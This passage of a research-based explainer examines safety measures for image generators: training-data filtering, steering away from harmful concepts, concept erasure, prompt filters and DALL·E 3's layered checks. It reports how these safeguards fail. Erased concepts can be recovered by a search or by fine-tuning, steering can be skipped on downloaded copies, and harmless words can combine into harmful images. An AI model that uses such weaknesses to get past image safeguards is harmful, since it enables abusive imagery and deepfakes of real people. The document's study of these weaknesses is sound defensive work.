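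In *No Safe Dose*, the floor was 9.6% with Safe-CLIP and 14.7% with ordinary CLIP, a reduction of about a third. The paper reports a 42% reduction because it compares Safe-CLIP with the default encoder, at 16.6%, but ordinary CLIP is the fairer comparison. Even the smaller reduction is a larger effect than filtering had. Both versions of CLIP scored below the default encoder on a measure of how much people like the images, so adopting Safe-CLIP might reduce image quality.

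A safer encoder reduces unsafe output, but this doesn't prove that the old encoder caused it. The encoder passes the user's request to the generator, and a generator that receives only half of a harmful request will produce fewer harmful images, wherever it learned to make them. In November the researchers reported that they had calculated the average difference between the encoder's outputs for harmful and harmless prompts and removed it during generation, but the rate of unsafe output didn't fall. They now attribute the remaining unsafe output mainly to the generator and its ability to combine things.

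### Combining harmless parts

Composition is a model's ability to generate an image of things that never appeared together in its training data. A picture of a stabbing needs a person, a knife and a red stain, and all three appear in harmless photos. A filter that examines one image at a time is not designed to remove such photos.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, studied this ability with small generators trained only on simple shapes, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The four shapes and eight colours made 32 combinations. A model trained on 11 of them drew the right shape in 93% of its attempts at the others, and the right colour in 95%. When trained on three quarters of the combinations, it drew all the rest correctly. With the total number of images fixed, training on more combinations helped,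 but training on more pictures of each one did not.

The models did much worse outside the range of their training. Those trained on two to seven circles drew the right number only about half the time when prompted for zero, one, eight or nine. The models also failed to combine some pairs of skills, such as shape and number.

Other researchers have found composition in more realistic pictures. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) includes an example in which a model is prompted for a cow jumping over a candlestick. Only two of the model's training captions mentioned both a cow and a candlestick, and neither described such a scene. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) tests new combinations of gender, hair colour and smile in photos of faces, and finds that models combine better when the training descriptions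 are complete. Makers now use detailed machine-written captions to improve their generators, and these captions may therefore also make it easier for the generators to assemble a harmful scene from harmless parts.

*No Safe Dose* infers composition only by ruling out some other causes. The researchers didn't remove an ingredient, such as knives, from the training data and check whether pictures of stabbings disappeared. Removing a whole ingredient can work, though it can leave a generator that few customers would want. Creţu and colleagues point out that when OpenAI's researchers trained a version of GLIDE on data without people, they could not get it to draw people.

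### Why nudity responds more than hate

The effect of filtering varied greatly by category. The table gives the share of all 10,000 images that LlavaGuard placed in each of six categories.

| Category | 0% unsafe data | 1.2% | 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Sexual content | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Violence | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Weapons and drugs | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
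| Hate | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Filtering the original data cut nudity by 40% and violence by 9%. It did not reduce hate, which rose from 45 images to 57, a difference that could easily be chance. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to be trained on images of naked bodies to learn what they look like, whereas a hateful picture gets its meaning from context. For example, a cartoon that compares a group of people to animals needs to show only people and animals. Hate and self-harm did increase with the most contaminated training set, so training data may affect them, but the numbers are small.

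The number of images a filter removes is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's output. Weapons and drugs were the largest category of flagged training images, at 37.5%, yet training on even the most contaminated set raised the share of generated images in that category by less than one percentage point.

The same contrast appears in models that people use. Friedrich and colleagues compared open-weight models released since 2022 and found that newer ones tend to produce more unsafe images. The rate of nude images stayed fairly flat while the rate of self-harm images rose. They attribute this difference to most large makers filtering their training data for nudity and pornography but paying less attention to other categories. But the models differ in many other ways. Newer ones follow prompts more closely and draw more realistically, which alone would raise the rate of unsafe images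 on prompts that ask for harm, so the trend doesn't show that makers have become more careless.

### Fine-tuning on safe images

Developers nearly always fine-tune a model before release, often on a small set of attractive pictures. The researchers fine-tuned all seven copies on about 3,100 images that all four classifiers labeled safe. The share of unsafe output rose in every copy, including from 16.6% to 25.3% in the copy trained on filtered data.

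The fine-tuning images can't have taught the model anything unsafe, at least by the classifiers' standards. The researchers think the model learned to produce more realistic images and so made better use of what it had learned before fine-tuning. Distorted pictures may have contributed to the increase, since training went through the small set more than a thousand times, but a much shorter run gave the same increase.

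Friedrich and colleagues stress that the safest and least safe copies kept their order, though the gap between the 0% and 9.6% copies shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The gap between filtered and unfiltered data matters more to a model's maker. It shrank from 4 points to 1.3, because the unfiltered copy rose only to 26.6%, so most of the benefit of filtering was lost. Safe-CLIP's advantage lasted better. In a similar test with the shorter run, the filtered model rose to 18.6% with that encoder, against 24.5% with the default one.

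This result comes from one small model and one set of pictures. But if it holds for commercial generators, a developer that tests its model before fine-tuning will overestimate how safe the released version is.

### Filtering out children

Composition is also why child-safety groups want model makers to do more than remove known CSAM. A model that has learned about both children and adult sexual content might combine them. Thorn, a child-protection organization, and the non-profit All Tech Is Human therefore recommend keeping images of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual material. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

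Creţu and colleagues tested whether such filtering works. Because the law forbids testing with abuse material, they used a child wearing glasses as a benign stand-in. They removed images of children from the training data, kept images of glasses, and checked whether the model could still generate a child wearing glasses.

Researchers tested more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best method found 93.9% of the images with children but also flagged 35% of those without. The researchers used it to filter two datasets, one of 2.3 million varied images and one of 34 million images with faces. It removed about 27% of each, but they estimated that roughly 9,800 images of children remained in the first and 519,000 in the second.

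They then trained generators on the filtered and unfiltered versions and asked people to judge the pictures. Generators trained on the filtered data needed 12 attempts for a 95% chance of producing at least one picture of a child with glasses when the smaller dataset was used, and 9 with the larger. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, estimates the extra effort at up to about ten prompts and quotes Creţu's conclusion that producing the images after filtering is "not hard enough to stop a determined user".

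The filter had a larger effect than these counts show. Judges estimated the children's average age at 7 or 8 in pictures from the unfiltered models and about 15 in pictures from the filtered ones. The filtered models were worse at depicting young children, even in pictures that counted as successes.

A child with glasses is also a much simpler picture than the material the filter is meant to prevent, and Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm the two kinds of image behave alike. The generators were small, too. The researchers expect filters to be even less effective on the billions of images companies use, because more images of children would slip through. The results from their larger dataset are consistent with this, though the two datasets differed in more than size.

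To test what would happen if a filter missed nothing, the researchers also prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model had finished training. None of their prompts produced it, so complete removal can stop a model from drawing something distinctive. But further training on pictures of the character taught the model to draw it, so complete removal gives less protection once people can download a model.

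### Side effects on "mother" and "playground"

Removing images of children from the training data changed other pictures too. Models trained on the filtered data produced older-looking women for the prompt "mother". With the dataset of faces, "mother" and "woman" also gave more pictures that looked like paintings, and "playground" gave fewer recognizable playgrounds. That dataset contains only images with a face, and most people in playgrounds are children, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds. The other dataset had many images without people, and its playgrounds remained after filtering.

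Creţu and colleagues tried a filter with fewer false positives. It fixed two of these problems on the face dataset but caused new ones on the other dataset, where playgrounds became rarer. Some side effects are probably unavoidable, because correctly removing an image of a child at a playground also removes an example of a playground.

### How many tries it takes

Creţu and colleagues measured protection by the number of tries a user needs. Setting the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, to 95% and solving for n gives

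n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r), rounded up

If each try has a 10% chance of success, a user needs 29 tries to have a 95% chance of at least one success. At 1%, the user needs 299 tries, which take about half an hour at six seconds each. At 0.1%, the user needs 2,995. Cutting the success rate by a factor of ten therefore requires about ten times as many tries. The 12 tries in the child-filtering study correspond to a success rate of about 22%.

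The filter in *No Safe Dose* does little to slow someone seeking a harmful image. It lowered the rate of harmful images on harm-seeking prompts from 22.8% to 18.3%, which by the same formula raises the number of tries needed from 12 to 15.

Some prompts are more likely than others to produce an unsafe image, which that calculation ignores. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 of their prompts 16 times each on the filtered model, and about 15.6% of the images were unsafe. If every prompt had carried that risk, only about 7% of them would have produced no unsafe images in 16 tries. The actual figure was 57%. Another 40% produced unsafe images on some tries, and 2% on every try. The risk is concentrated in fewer than half of the prompts, and for those a user needs fewer tries than the average suggests. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the unfiltered model, so it isn't clear whether filtering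 makes some prompts safe or only lowers the odds on all of them.

The formula also assumes that nobody intervenes between tries. The maker of a closed model can suspend an account after repeated violations, but nobody counts the tries on a downloaded copy.

### Why filter anyway

A filter that leaves four fifths of the unsafe images may still be worth having, because it reduces the number that later checks have to catch. Suppose that an output check catches 90% of unsafe images and users send 10,000 prompts like those in *No Safe Dose*. The check would miss 206 unsafe images from the unfiltered model, 166 from the filtered one, and 96 if the filter were combined with Safe-CLIP.

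Filtering also had no measurable effect on image quality in that study. On a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, the filtered model scored 28.1 and the unfiltered one 27.9, and both models' pictures matched their captions equally well. Such averages can miss changes in particular subjects. Creţu and colleagues found that a similar overall measure hardly changed after filtering, even though the filter had altered the pictures of the mothers and playgrounds. A maker should therefore also check the subjects most likely to appear in the images it removes, as OpenAI did when it noticed that female chief executives had disappeared.

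Labeling training images takes a modest amount of computation for a large developer. LlavaGuard took about 370 hours of processor time to label the 7.94 million images, about three times the amount used to train one of the small models. At the same speed, a billion images would take about 47,000 hours. A simpler classifier would be faster, and the developer has to label the images only once.

The case for filtering is strongest for nudity, where it cut output by 40%, and very weak for hate. Black Forest Labs argues that limiting a model's exposure to sexual material also makes it harder for users to combine lawful elements into an unlawful image. Sethi's experiments partly support this, because models combined familiar things well but did poorly with things outside their training. The benefit depends on removing nearly all examples of an element from the training data, and on later fine-tuning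 not reversing the effect.

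## Safeguards inside the model, and what remains when anyone can download it

A developer can also add safeguards to a trained generator, either by steering each image away from harmful content while the model is generating it or by changing the model's parameters so that it no longer produces a particular kind of content.

### Steering away from a harmful concept

Ordinary guidance already steers each picture towards the prompt, by exaggerating the difference that the prompt makes to the estimated noise. In symbols:

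estimate used = ε(z) + s × [ε(z, p) − ε(z)]

Here z is the noisy grid, p is the encoded prompt, ε(z, p) is the estimate with the prompt, ε(z) is the estimate without it, and s is the multiplier, which was 7.5 in the earlier example.

In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues added a third estimate, for which the denoiser receives a description of what the picture should not contain. Their description, h, is a list of 20 words and phrases, including "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "theft". The program subtracts a safety term, γ:

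estimate used = ε(z) + s × [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ]

γ = μ × [ε(z, h) − ε(z)]

The bracket in the second line is the direction in which the harmful description would pull the picture. The factor μ sets how hard to push the other way, and the program calculates it separately for each number in the grid:

μ = the smaller of 1 and s_h × |ε(z, p) − ε(z, h)|, if ε(z, p) − ε(z, h) < λ

μ = 0 otherwise

The threshold λ is a rough test of whether the prompt is pulling the picture towards the harmful description, and s_h sets how quickly μ reaches its limit of 1. (The paper prints "max" where its text describes an upper limit.)

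Suppose that for one number in the grid the denoiser estimates 0.10 without a prompt, 0.14 with the prompt and 0.15 with the harmful description. Ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40. At the method's medium setting, λ is 0.01 and s_h is 1,000, so μ is 1 and γ is 0.05. The result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.05) = 0.025, which is below the estimate without a prompt, so guidance no longer moves the number towards the prompt.

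Two refinements limit the damage to the rest of the picture. The milder settings make no corrections in the first 7 to 15 rounds, so the overall layout can form. The program also carries part of each correction into the next round, which helps when the harmful content fills much of the picture. At the medium setting, a prompt that would have produced a nude might produce a figure in a bikini, and stronger settings add more clothing.

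### The I2P test

To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues collected user-written prompts from Lexica, a site that stores Stable Diffusion pictures with their prompts. They searched for 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, and took the prompts of up to 250 images for each keyword. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts, the I2P set ("inappropriate image prompts"), which many later studies use. Few of the prompts look offensive, and a text classifier rated only 1.5% of them toxic.

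The researchers generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used two classifiers to evaluate them. The last column shows a standard measure of how much a model's pictures differ from real photos, where lower is better.

| Setting | Inappropriate, all prompts | Sexual prompts | Violence prompts | Distance from real photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 39% | 35% | 43% | 14.4 |
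| Weak | 29% | 23% | 36% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 19% | 14% | 23% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 13% | 9% | 17% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 9% | 6% | 14% | 18.8 |

The maximum setting cut the share of images flagged as inappropriate by about three quarters, from 39% to 9%. The researchers estimated that the classifiers' false positive rate was also roughly 9%, and they assumed that most of the images still flagged were harmless. False positives would also inflate the 39%, so the true reduction may be larger. The generated images' distance from real photos grew, but people who compared pictures judged those made with the safety term to be as good or better about 63% of the time.

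The method also helped with prompts that didn't ask for anything sexual. Without it, 35% of the images contained explicit nudity when the prompt was the name of a country followed by "body", averaged over 50 countries. For Japan the figure was over 75%, which the researchers traced to the way the training data depicts Asian women. The strong setting reduced the average to about 9% and the figure for Japan to 12%.

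The safety term works only if the model has learned what the harmful content it describes looks like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such material from the training data, whereas Black Forest Labs and OpenAI aim to remove all sexual images from theirs. Their results weaken that advice, because the safety term worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers had filtered its training data for sexual content.

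### DALL·E 3's second attempt

OpenAI used a related technique in DALL·E 3, whose early versions sometimes produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, including one for a leisurely picnic in the park. The system uses the technique only when an output check flags such a picture. It sends the prompt back to the generator with a special marker, and the generator draws a new picture, which the classifier that looks for sexual content helps to steer. As the picture forms, the program works out which small changes to the grid would lower the classifier's score and adjusts the grid accordingly.

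The user gets a picture instead of a refusal, and only flagged images need the extra work. On a set of prompts meant to provoke unintended or borderline sexual images, the launch version produced them 0.7% of the time. OpenAI gave no rate for the earlier version, and the launch version had other new safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how much the steering contributed.

### Erasing a concept from the parameters

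Steering has to run every time the model generates an image, so anyone with a copy of the model can leave it out. Concept erasure instead changes the model's parameters. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) presented ESD, an influential method that needs only the name of the concept and no training images.

The method starts with two copies of the denoiser. One stays frozen, and training adjusts the other until its estimate for the concept c satisfies

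ε_new(z, c) = ε_old(z) − η × [ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z)]

The term in brackets is the direction in which a word such as "gun" shifts the old model's estimate. The new model learns to shift its estimate the opposite way for that word, by an amount that η controls. If the old model estimates 0.10 without a prompt and 0.14 with "gun", and η is 1, the new model's target is 0.06. This is the same arithmetic as steering, but 1,000 training steps build it into the model.

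Some layers of the denoiser take the prompt as direct input, and changing only those layers removes a concept when the prompt names it. This suits the removal of an artist's style. Many prompts that produce nude images never mention nudity, so the researchers changed the other layers to remove it.

With one image generated per I2P prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the erased model produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI had trained from scratch on strictly filtered data, produced 417. Erasing took far less computing than training from scratch and left fewer such images, but version 2.0 also had a different text encoder, so the difference in counts can't be attributed only to erasing versus filtering.

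Erasure also outperformed steering in later tests. Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, ran several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the I2P prompts and counted detections of body parts, many of which were bellies, feet and armpits. For genitals and women's breasts alone, there were 260 detections with the unedited model, 102 with Safe Latent Diffusion's strong setting, 19 with ESD, and one with their own method, which retrains the text encoder much as Safe-CLIP does. They designed their method specifically for sexual content, and the test did not measure violence or hate.

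### Damage to harmless pictures

Related ideas share parameters, so removing one can harm others. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one per model, a classifier's average accuracy in recognizing the erased object fell from 78% to 13%. Its accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78% to 63%. Erasing "French horn" worked almost perfectly but cut recognition of the other objects from 76% to 49%. Erasing "church" often removed the crosses but left the building.

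With the removal strength, η, set to 1, the method removed 83% of nudity cases and reduced recognition of ordinary objects by 7%. Raising η to 10 removed 92% of nudity cases but reduced recognition by 34%.

*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had safeguards against nudity. It used 200 I2P prompts to test how well the safeguards removed nudity, and harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog" to test whether the model could still combine things correctly. The table gives a selection of the results.

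| Method | Nudity prompts it handled successfully | Change in score for combining things | Distance from real photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 17.9 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −84% | 73.1 |
| ADV | 100% | −37% | 18.5 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −3% | 18.5 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0% | 18.3 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93% | −11% | 18.0 |
| SPM | 59% | 0% | 18.0 |

EraseDiff's perfect score is worthless because the model can hardly draw anything. ADV's failure is more instructive because the usual measure of image quality barely changed, even though the model lost more than a third of its ability to put the right objects together.

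Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removing a concept and preserving the model's general ability, but ACE and ResAlign-u did both well. Most of the damage they caused was on prompts closer to the erased concept. When the researchers made the nudity prompts harmless, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man", the pictures from these two models matched the text 15% and 11% less well than the original model's.

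Art styles follow the same pattern. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that ESD removed its target style in 90% of images. Five other artists' styles were also missing from 37% of images, up from 6% before the edit, while five unrelated objects were unaffected.

It isn't always clear how much a model should lose when a concept is erased. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that a model with "vehicle" erased should also be unable to draw a car or a red car. By that standard, some of the damage to neighbouring concepts is intended. A maker that erases "nudity" has to decide whether to erase classical sculpture and medical drawings too.

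### Gone, or only harder to reach

A model that draws a dog when asked for a gun may have lost the ability to draw guns, or it may only have learned not to respond to the word. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first removal and the second avoidance in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. They erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then searched the edited models for traces of them. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept with ordinary prompts and in one of those searches.

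| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, after a search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 75% |
| ESD, prompt-reading layers | 4% | 66% | 71% |
| ESD, other layers | 1% | 32% | 70% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 52% |

All five methods look successful with ordinary prompts, but the search showed that the first two had mostly taught the model to avoid the concept. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept unlikely, came closest to removing it but did the most harm to unrelated concepts. A single search was not enough to judge a method. STEREO did well in this one, but in another the erased concept came back in 21% of images.

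Avoidance still has some value, since most users never search for traces. But erasure may also do worse on the concepts that matter most. *On the Limitations of Concept Unlearning as a Mitigation Strategy* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested ESD, UCE and a simpler steering method on the concept "child", which a maker might erase for the same reason Creţu and colleagues filtered children out of training data. The methods worked significantly less well on "child" than on ordinary objects, and detailed prompts weakened them further. Current generators accept very long prompts, so tests with short prompts probably overstate how well these methods work.

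Much of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Earlier studies had used different prompts, measures and settings, so Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) built a shared test for twelve methods in *eval-unlearn*, also starting with that model. Results on newer models are uneven. The method in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* removed 93% of its targets from a FLUX model but only 75% from SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) improved the removal of nudity from FLUX.1 [dev] by accounting for how the starting noise affects the result, but some failures remained.

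### When anyone can run the model

Gandikota and colleagues believed that erasing a concept from a model made its parameters safe to distribute. Users can switch off a separate filter, such as Stable Diffusion's safety checker, but an erased concept should stay erased in every copy of the model.

But people who download a model often fine-tune it, and this can bring an erased concept back by accident. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion with several methods, then fine-tuned each resulting model on four photos of a dog. After erasure with ESD, 2% of gun prompts produced a gun. One common way of fine-tuning raised this to 24%, and two others raised it to 6% and 10%. After erasure with UCE, the rate began at 8% and rose to between 10% and 14%. The rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests only about 50 images per test, so the smaller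 differences mean little.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to parts of the denoiser that fine-tuning hardly changes. When an erasure method alters those parts, later fine-tuning tends to move them back towards their original state. Their method leaves 30 such parts alone and changes others instead. After fine-tuning on the dog photos, guns appeared in 6% of its images, compared with 34% for a version that did not protect those parts. No method in the study, including theirs, guarantees that a concept stays erased if someone deliberately trains the model on it again.

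Fine-tuning can also teach a model things that no filter or erasure was aimed at, such as the face of a particular private person.

### Downloadable models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the best count of such models. It examines variants of open-weight models on two hosting sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. Most variants are small add-on files that change the images a base model produces. The researchers worked from names, tags and descriptions and, for ethical reasons, generated no images.

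They first collected every variant on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders use for models of real people. There were 34,439, and people downloaded them 14.9 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of the hundred most popular, 97 depicted women.

Some of the people depicted were not famous. More than a thousand of the variants had a tag referring to Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Some uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photos. In ordinary training, by an earlier estimate, a generator needs far more, 200 to 600 images, before it starts to imitate a face.

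Tags can be wrong, so the researchers also labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants by hand, after leaving out those with few downloads. About 2,080 depicted real people, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the variants of Flux, the newer model. Of the variants depicting real people, 96% depicted women.

These figures count models and downloads rather than images. One download can lead to thousands of images or none, and some will be harmless portraits. About 15% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy" and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw", but the site's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid such words. The study also missed everything that people make and share privately. During the research, Hawkins worked for Google DeepMind, which makes a competing closed model, though anyone could check the counts against the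 sites' public data.

A small group did much of the uploading. About 2,800 accounts had posted "Celebrity" variants. Half of them had posted only one variant, but one account had posted 975. Banning the busiest uploaders would therefore remove many models quickly, but many occasional uploaders would remain.

### What makers and hosting sites do

Makers of open-weight models can do the most before release. For FLUX.2 [dev], Black Forest Labs combined data filtering with fine-tuning to suppress certain concepts, and since release it has relied on its licence and takedown requests. Li and colleagues recommend that makers also check whether suppression survives fine-tuning, because a test on release day can't show that.

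Hawkins and colleagues suggest stronger filtering of sexual material before training and watermarks that identify the base model behind a picture. They expect limited benefit from either, because users can fine-tune the model and may be able to remove the watermark.

Hosting sites have more control over variants because they can delete them. When the Oxford researchers examined its rules, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and sexual content made without consent. They still found almost 200 variants there for generating images of real people, and found no mention of consent on any of the variants' pages.

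Civitai prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context", but this rule applied only to the pictures on its site. A model variant could stay up if its sample images were decent, whatever users made with it. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people altogether.

Enforcement can work when a site makes the effort. Civitai also banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no model on the site designed to produce them. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for CSAM and removing five to ten models a month. But a ban on one site doesn't remove copies that people already have, and it may send some uploaders to sites with looser rules.

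### The case for open release

Open release has benefits. Users can adapt a model to a subject or style that its maker never considered, and can run it without sending their prompts or photos to a company. Most seem to use this freedom for ordinary purposes, since 93% of the Stable Diffusion variants that the Oxford researchers labelled did not depict real people, and under 4% had names that advertised sexual content.

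Open models also let outsiders test safeguards. The erasure experiments described here needed access to a model's parameters, and so did the discovery that some erased concepts were only hidden. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same with DALL·E 3, so the public has to trust OpenAI's 0.7% figure.

However, an open release is permanent. xAI could restrict Grok's image tools within days in January 2026, but a developer cannot restrict a model that people have already downloaded. The people whom the model's variants depict also had no say in its release.

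Defenders of open release can fairly argue that holding back a model no better than its predecessors achieves little, because capable models are already in circulation. But a better open model may add to the harm even when older ones are freely available. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, and by December uploaders were adding almost 2,400 a month. In December, 44% of the Flux add-ons in the hand-labelled sample depicted real people. The timing suggests that Flux contributed to the increase but doesn't prove it.

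## Checking and rewriting the user's request

A company that runs its generator on its own servers can check every prompt before generation starts. This also saves computing, because refused prompts never reach the generator. The four main kinds of check range from word lists to language models that apply a written policy.

### Word blocklists

The simplest check compares the prompt with a list of forbidden words and phrases, and blocks the request if it finds a match. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney, a closed image generator, has used such a list.

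A blocklist is fast and its decisions are easy to explain, but it makes errors because it matches words rather than meanings. A list that contains "shoot" blocks prompts for a fashion shoot or a bamboo shoot, but allows a description of a gunfight that doesn't use the word.

Lists work better for names, which have few synonyms. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI kept one list of public figures and another of living artists, whose styles the system refused to imitate. Someone has to keep such lists up to date, and no list can cover every private person.

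### Classifiers trained on labelled prompts

A trained classifier takes the text of the prompt and returns a score for each category, such as 0.92 for violence. The system blocks the prompt if any score is above a set threshold. Developers train the classifier on thousands of examples that they collect and label safe or unsafe according to their policy. It can then recognize a gunfight described in words that aren't on any blocklist, if it learned from similar descriptions.

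OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer the policy's rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, because the policy itself isn't part of the training. If most of the training prompts that mention swords are violent, the classifier may flag a request for a museum catalogue of swords. It may also give a low score to a kind of harm that was missing from its examples. When the policy changes, developers have to retrain the classifier, often with new or relabelled examples.

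### Distance from known harmful concepts

A text encoder produces similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, so a program can measure how close a prompt is to a harmful concept or to known harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues built Latent Guard, a filter that works this way.

An ordinary encoder isn't accurate enough for this, because the other words in a prompt affect the result. In "a man gets murdered", three of the four words are harmless. The researchers trained a small extra network on top of the encoder. They used a language model to write unsafe prompts about hundreds of concepts, along with a safe version of each, such as "a man gets kissed". Training moved the unsafe prompt's numbers towards those for "murder" and the safe prompt's numbers away from them. The network also learned to give more weight to words related to the concept it is checking.

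The filter applies this rule:

allow prompt p if D(c, p) ≥ γ for every concept c on the list; otherwise block it

D is the cosine distance between the numbers for the concept and the numbers for the prompt. It is 0 when the two sets point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. The threshold γ is the smallest distance the maker accepts.

Suppose γ is 0.5. The filter blocks "a man gets murdered" if its distance from "murder" is 0.2, and allows "a man gets kissed" if its distance is 0.9. A prompt for a murder mystery dinner poster might have a distance of 0.4, and the filter would wrongly block it. Lowering γ to 0.3 would let that prompt through, along with any violent prompts at a similar distance.

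The maker can add a concept to the list without retraining. Liu and colleagues give the example of a new president's name after an election. The check also needs little computing, since the generator has to encode the prompt anyway.

In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing a prompt with one harmful concept at a time makes filters miss harmful prompts just beyond the threshold and block too many harmless ones. They propose comparing each prompt with groups of both harmful and harmless prompts. The dinner poster might then pass, because it would be closer to other party invitations than to descriptions of killings.

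### Language models that apply a written policy

The most capable kind of prompt check is a language model that takes the policy and the request and returns a decision with the reasoning behind it. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard, based on a tool it uses internally.

To train the internal tool, OpenAI gave a reasoning model policies and content to classify, and rewarded it when its decisions matched those of human experts. The model learned to apply policies in general, so a policy can change without retraining. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, a developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions. A company that wants to allow blood in historical battle scenes can add a sentence to the policy, and the new rule applies from the next request. OpenAI's *Helping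 developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes a set of safety policies for teenagers, which the company published that March as prompts that developers could use with these models.

Such a model can also take context into account, for example by distinguishing a murder mystery dinner from a murder, if the policy explains which of them matters. But a vague policy is likely to produce inconsistent decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning.

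OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports F1 scores on two public sets of text. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. The larger model scored 82.9% on one set and 79.3% on the other, so it made many errors on both.

To save time, OpenAI sometimes runs a small, fast classifier first and passes only the suspicious items to the reasoning model. This limits the whole system's recall. If the first classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and the second model recognizes 90% of those, the two together catch about 86%.

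### Harmless words, harmful picture

Even a filter that understood every prompt perfectly would miss some harmful images, because the prompt doesn't fully determine the picture. The generator starts from different noise on each attempt and fills in everything the user left out. For example, an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a real pop star when asked for "a famous pop-star".

Harmless words can also combine to produce an unpleasant image. *SafeEditor* (2025) includes a prompt made up of the words "cavity", "face", "man" and "trypophobia" (discomfort at clusters of small holes), from which Stable Diffusion produced a skeleton covered in holes.

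OpenAI named another weakness, "visual synonyms", meaning innocent words for something that looks like a prohibited image. It concluded that checking the prompt is not enough and that a system needs several layers.

A prompt's wording can be a poor guide to the image it produces. Few of the I2P prompts look offensive, but they often produce inappropriate images. OpenAI found the opposite problem when it tried to label images as safe or unsafe by classifying their prompts. Prompts flagged as unsafe produced safe images often enough to make the labels unreliable.

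### The layers around DALL·E 3

DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in October 2023, combined most of these methods. Users sent requests to ChatGPT, which could refuse them. Classifiers checked the messages between the user and ChatGPT, and blocklists covered several categories. ChatGPT then rewrote the request as a detailed prompt for the generator, and the system checked the finished picture.

Public figures are the best documented example. During an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures, just under 2.6% of the total. It then refused more requests, lengthened its blocklist and added an output check.

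OpenAI then tested the system with 500 prompts from the trial that were especially likely to produce an image of a public figure. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image system, including its output check, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced an image of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced images without one.

No single layer would have been enough, since ChatGPT let through nearly two thirds of these prompts. But the test doesn't show how many refusals were necessary, because some of the refused prompts might have produced harmless pictures and OpenAI reported no false positive rate for them.

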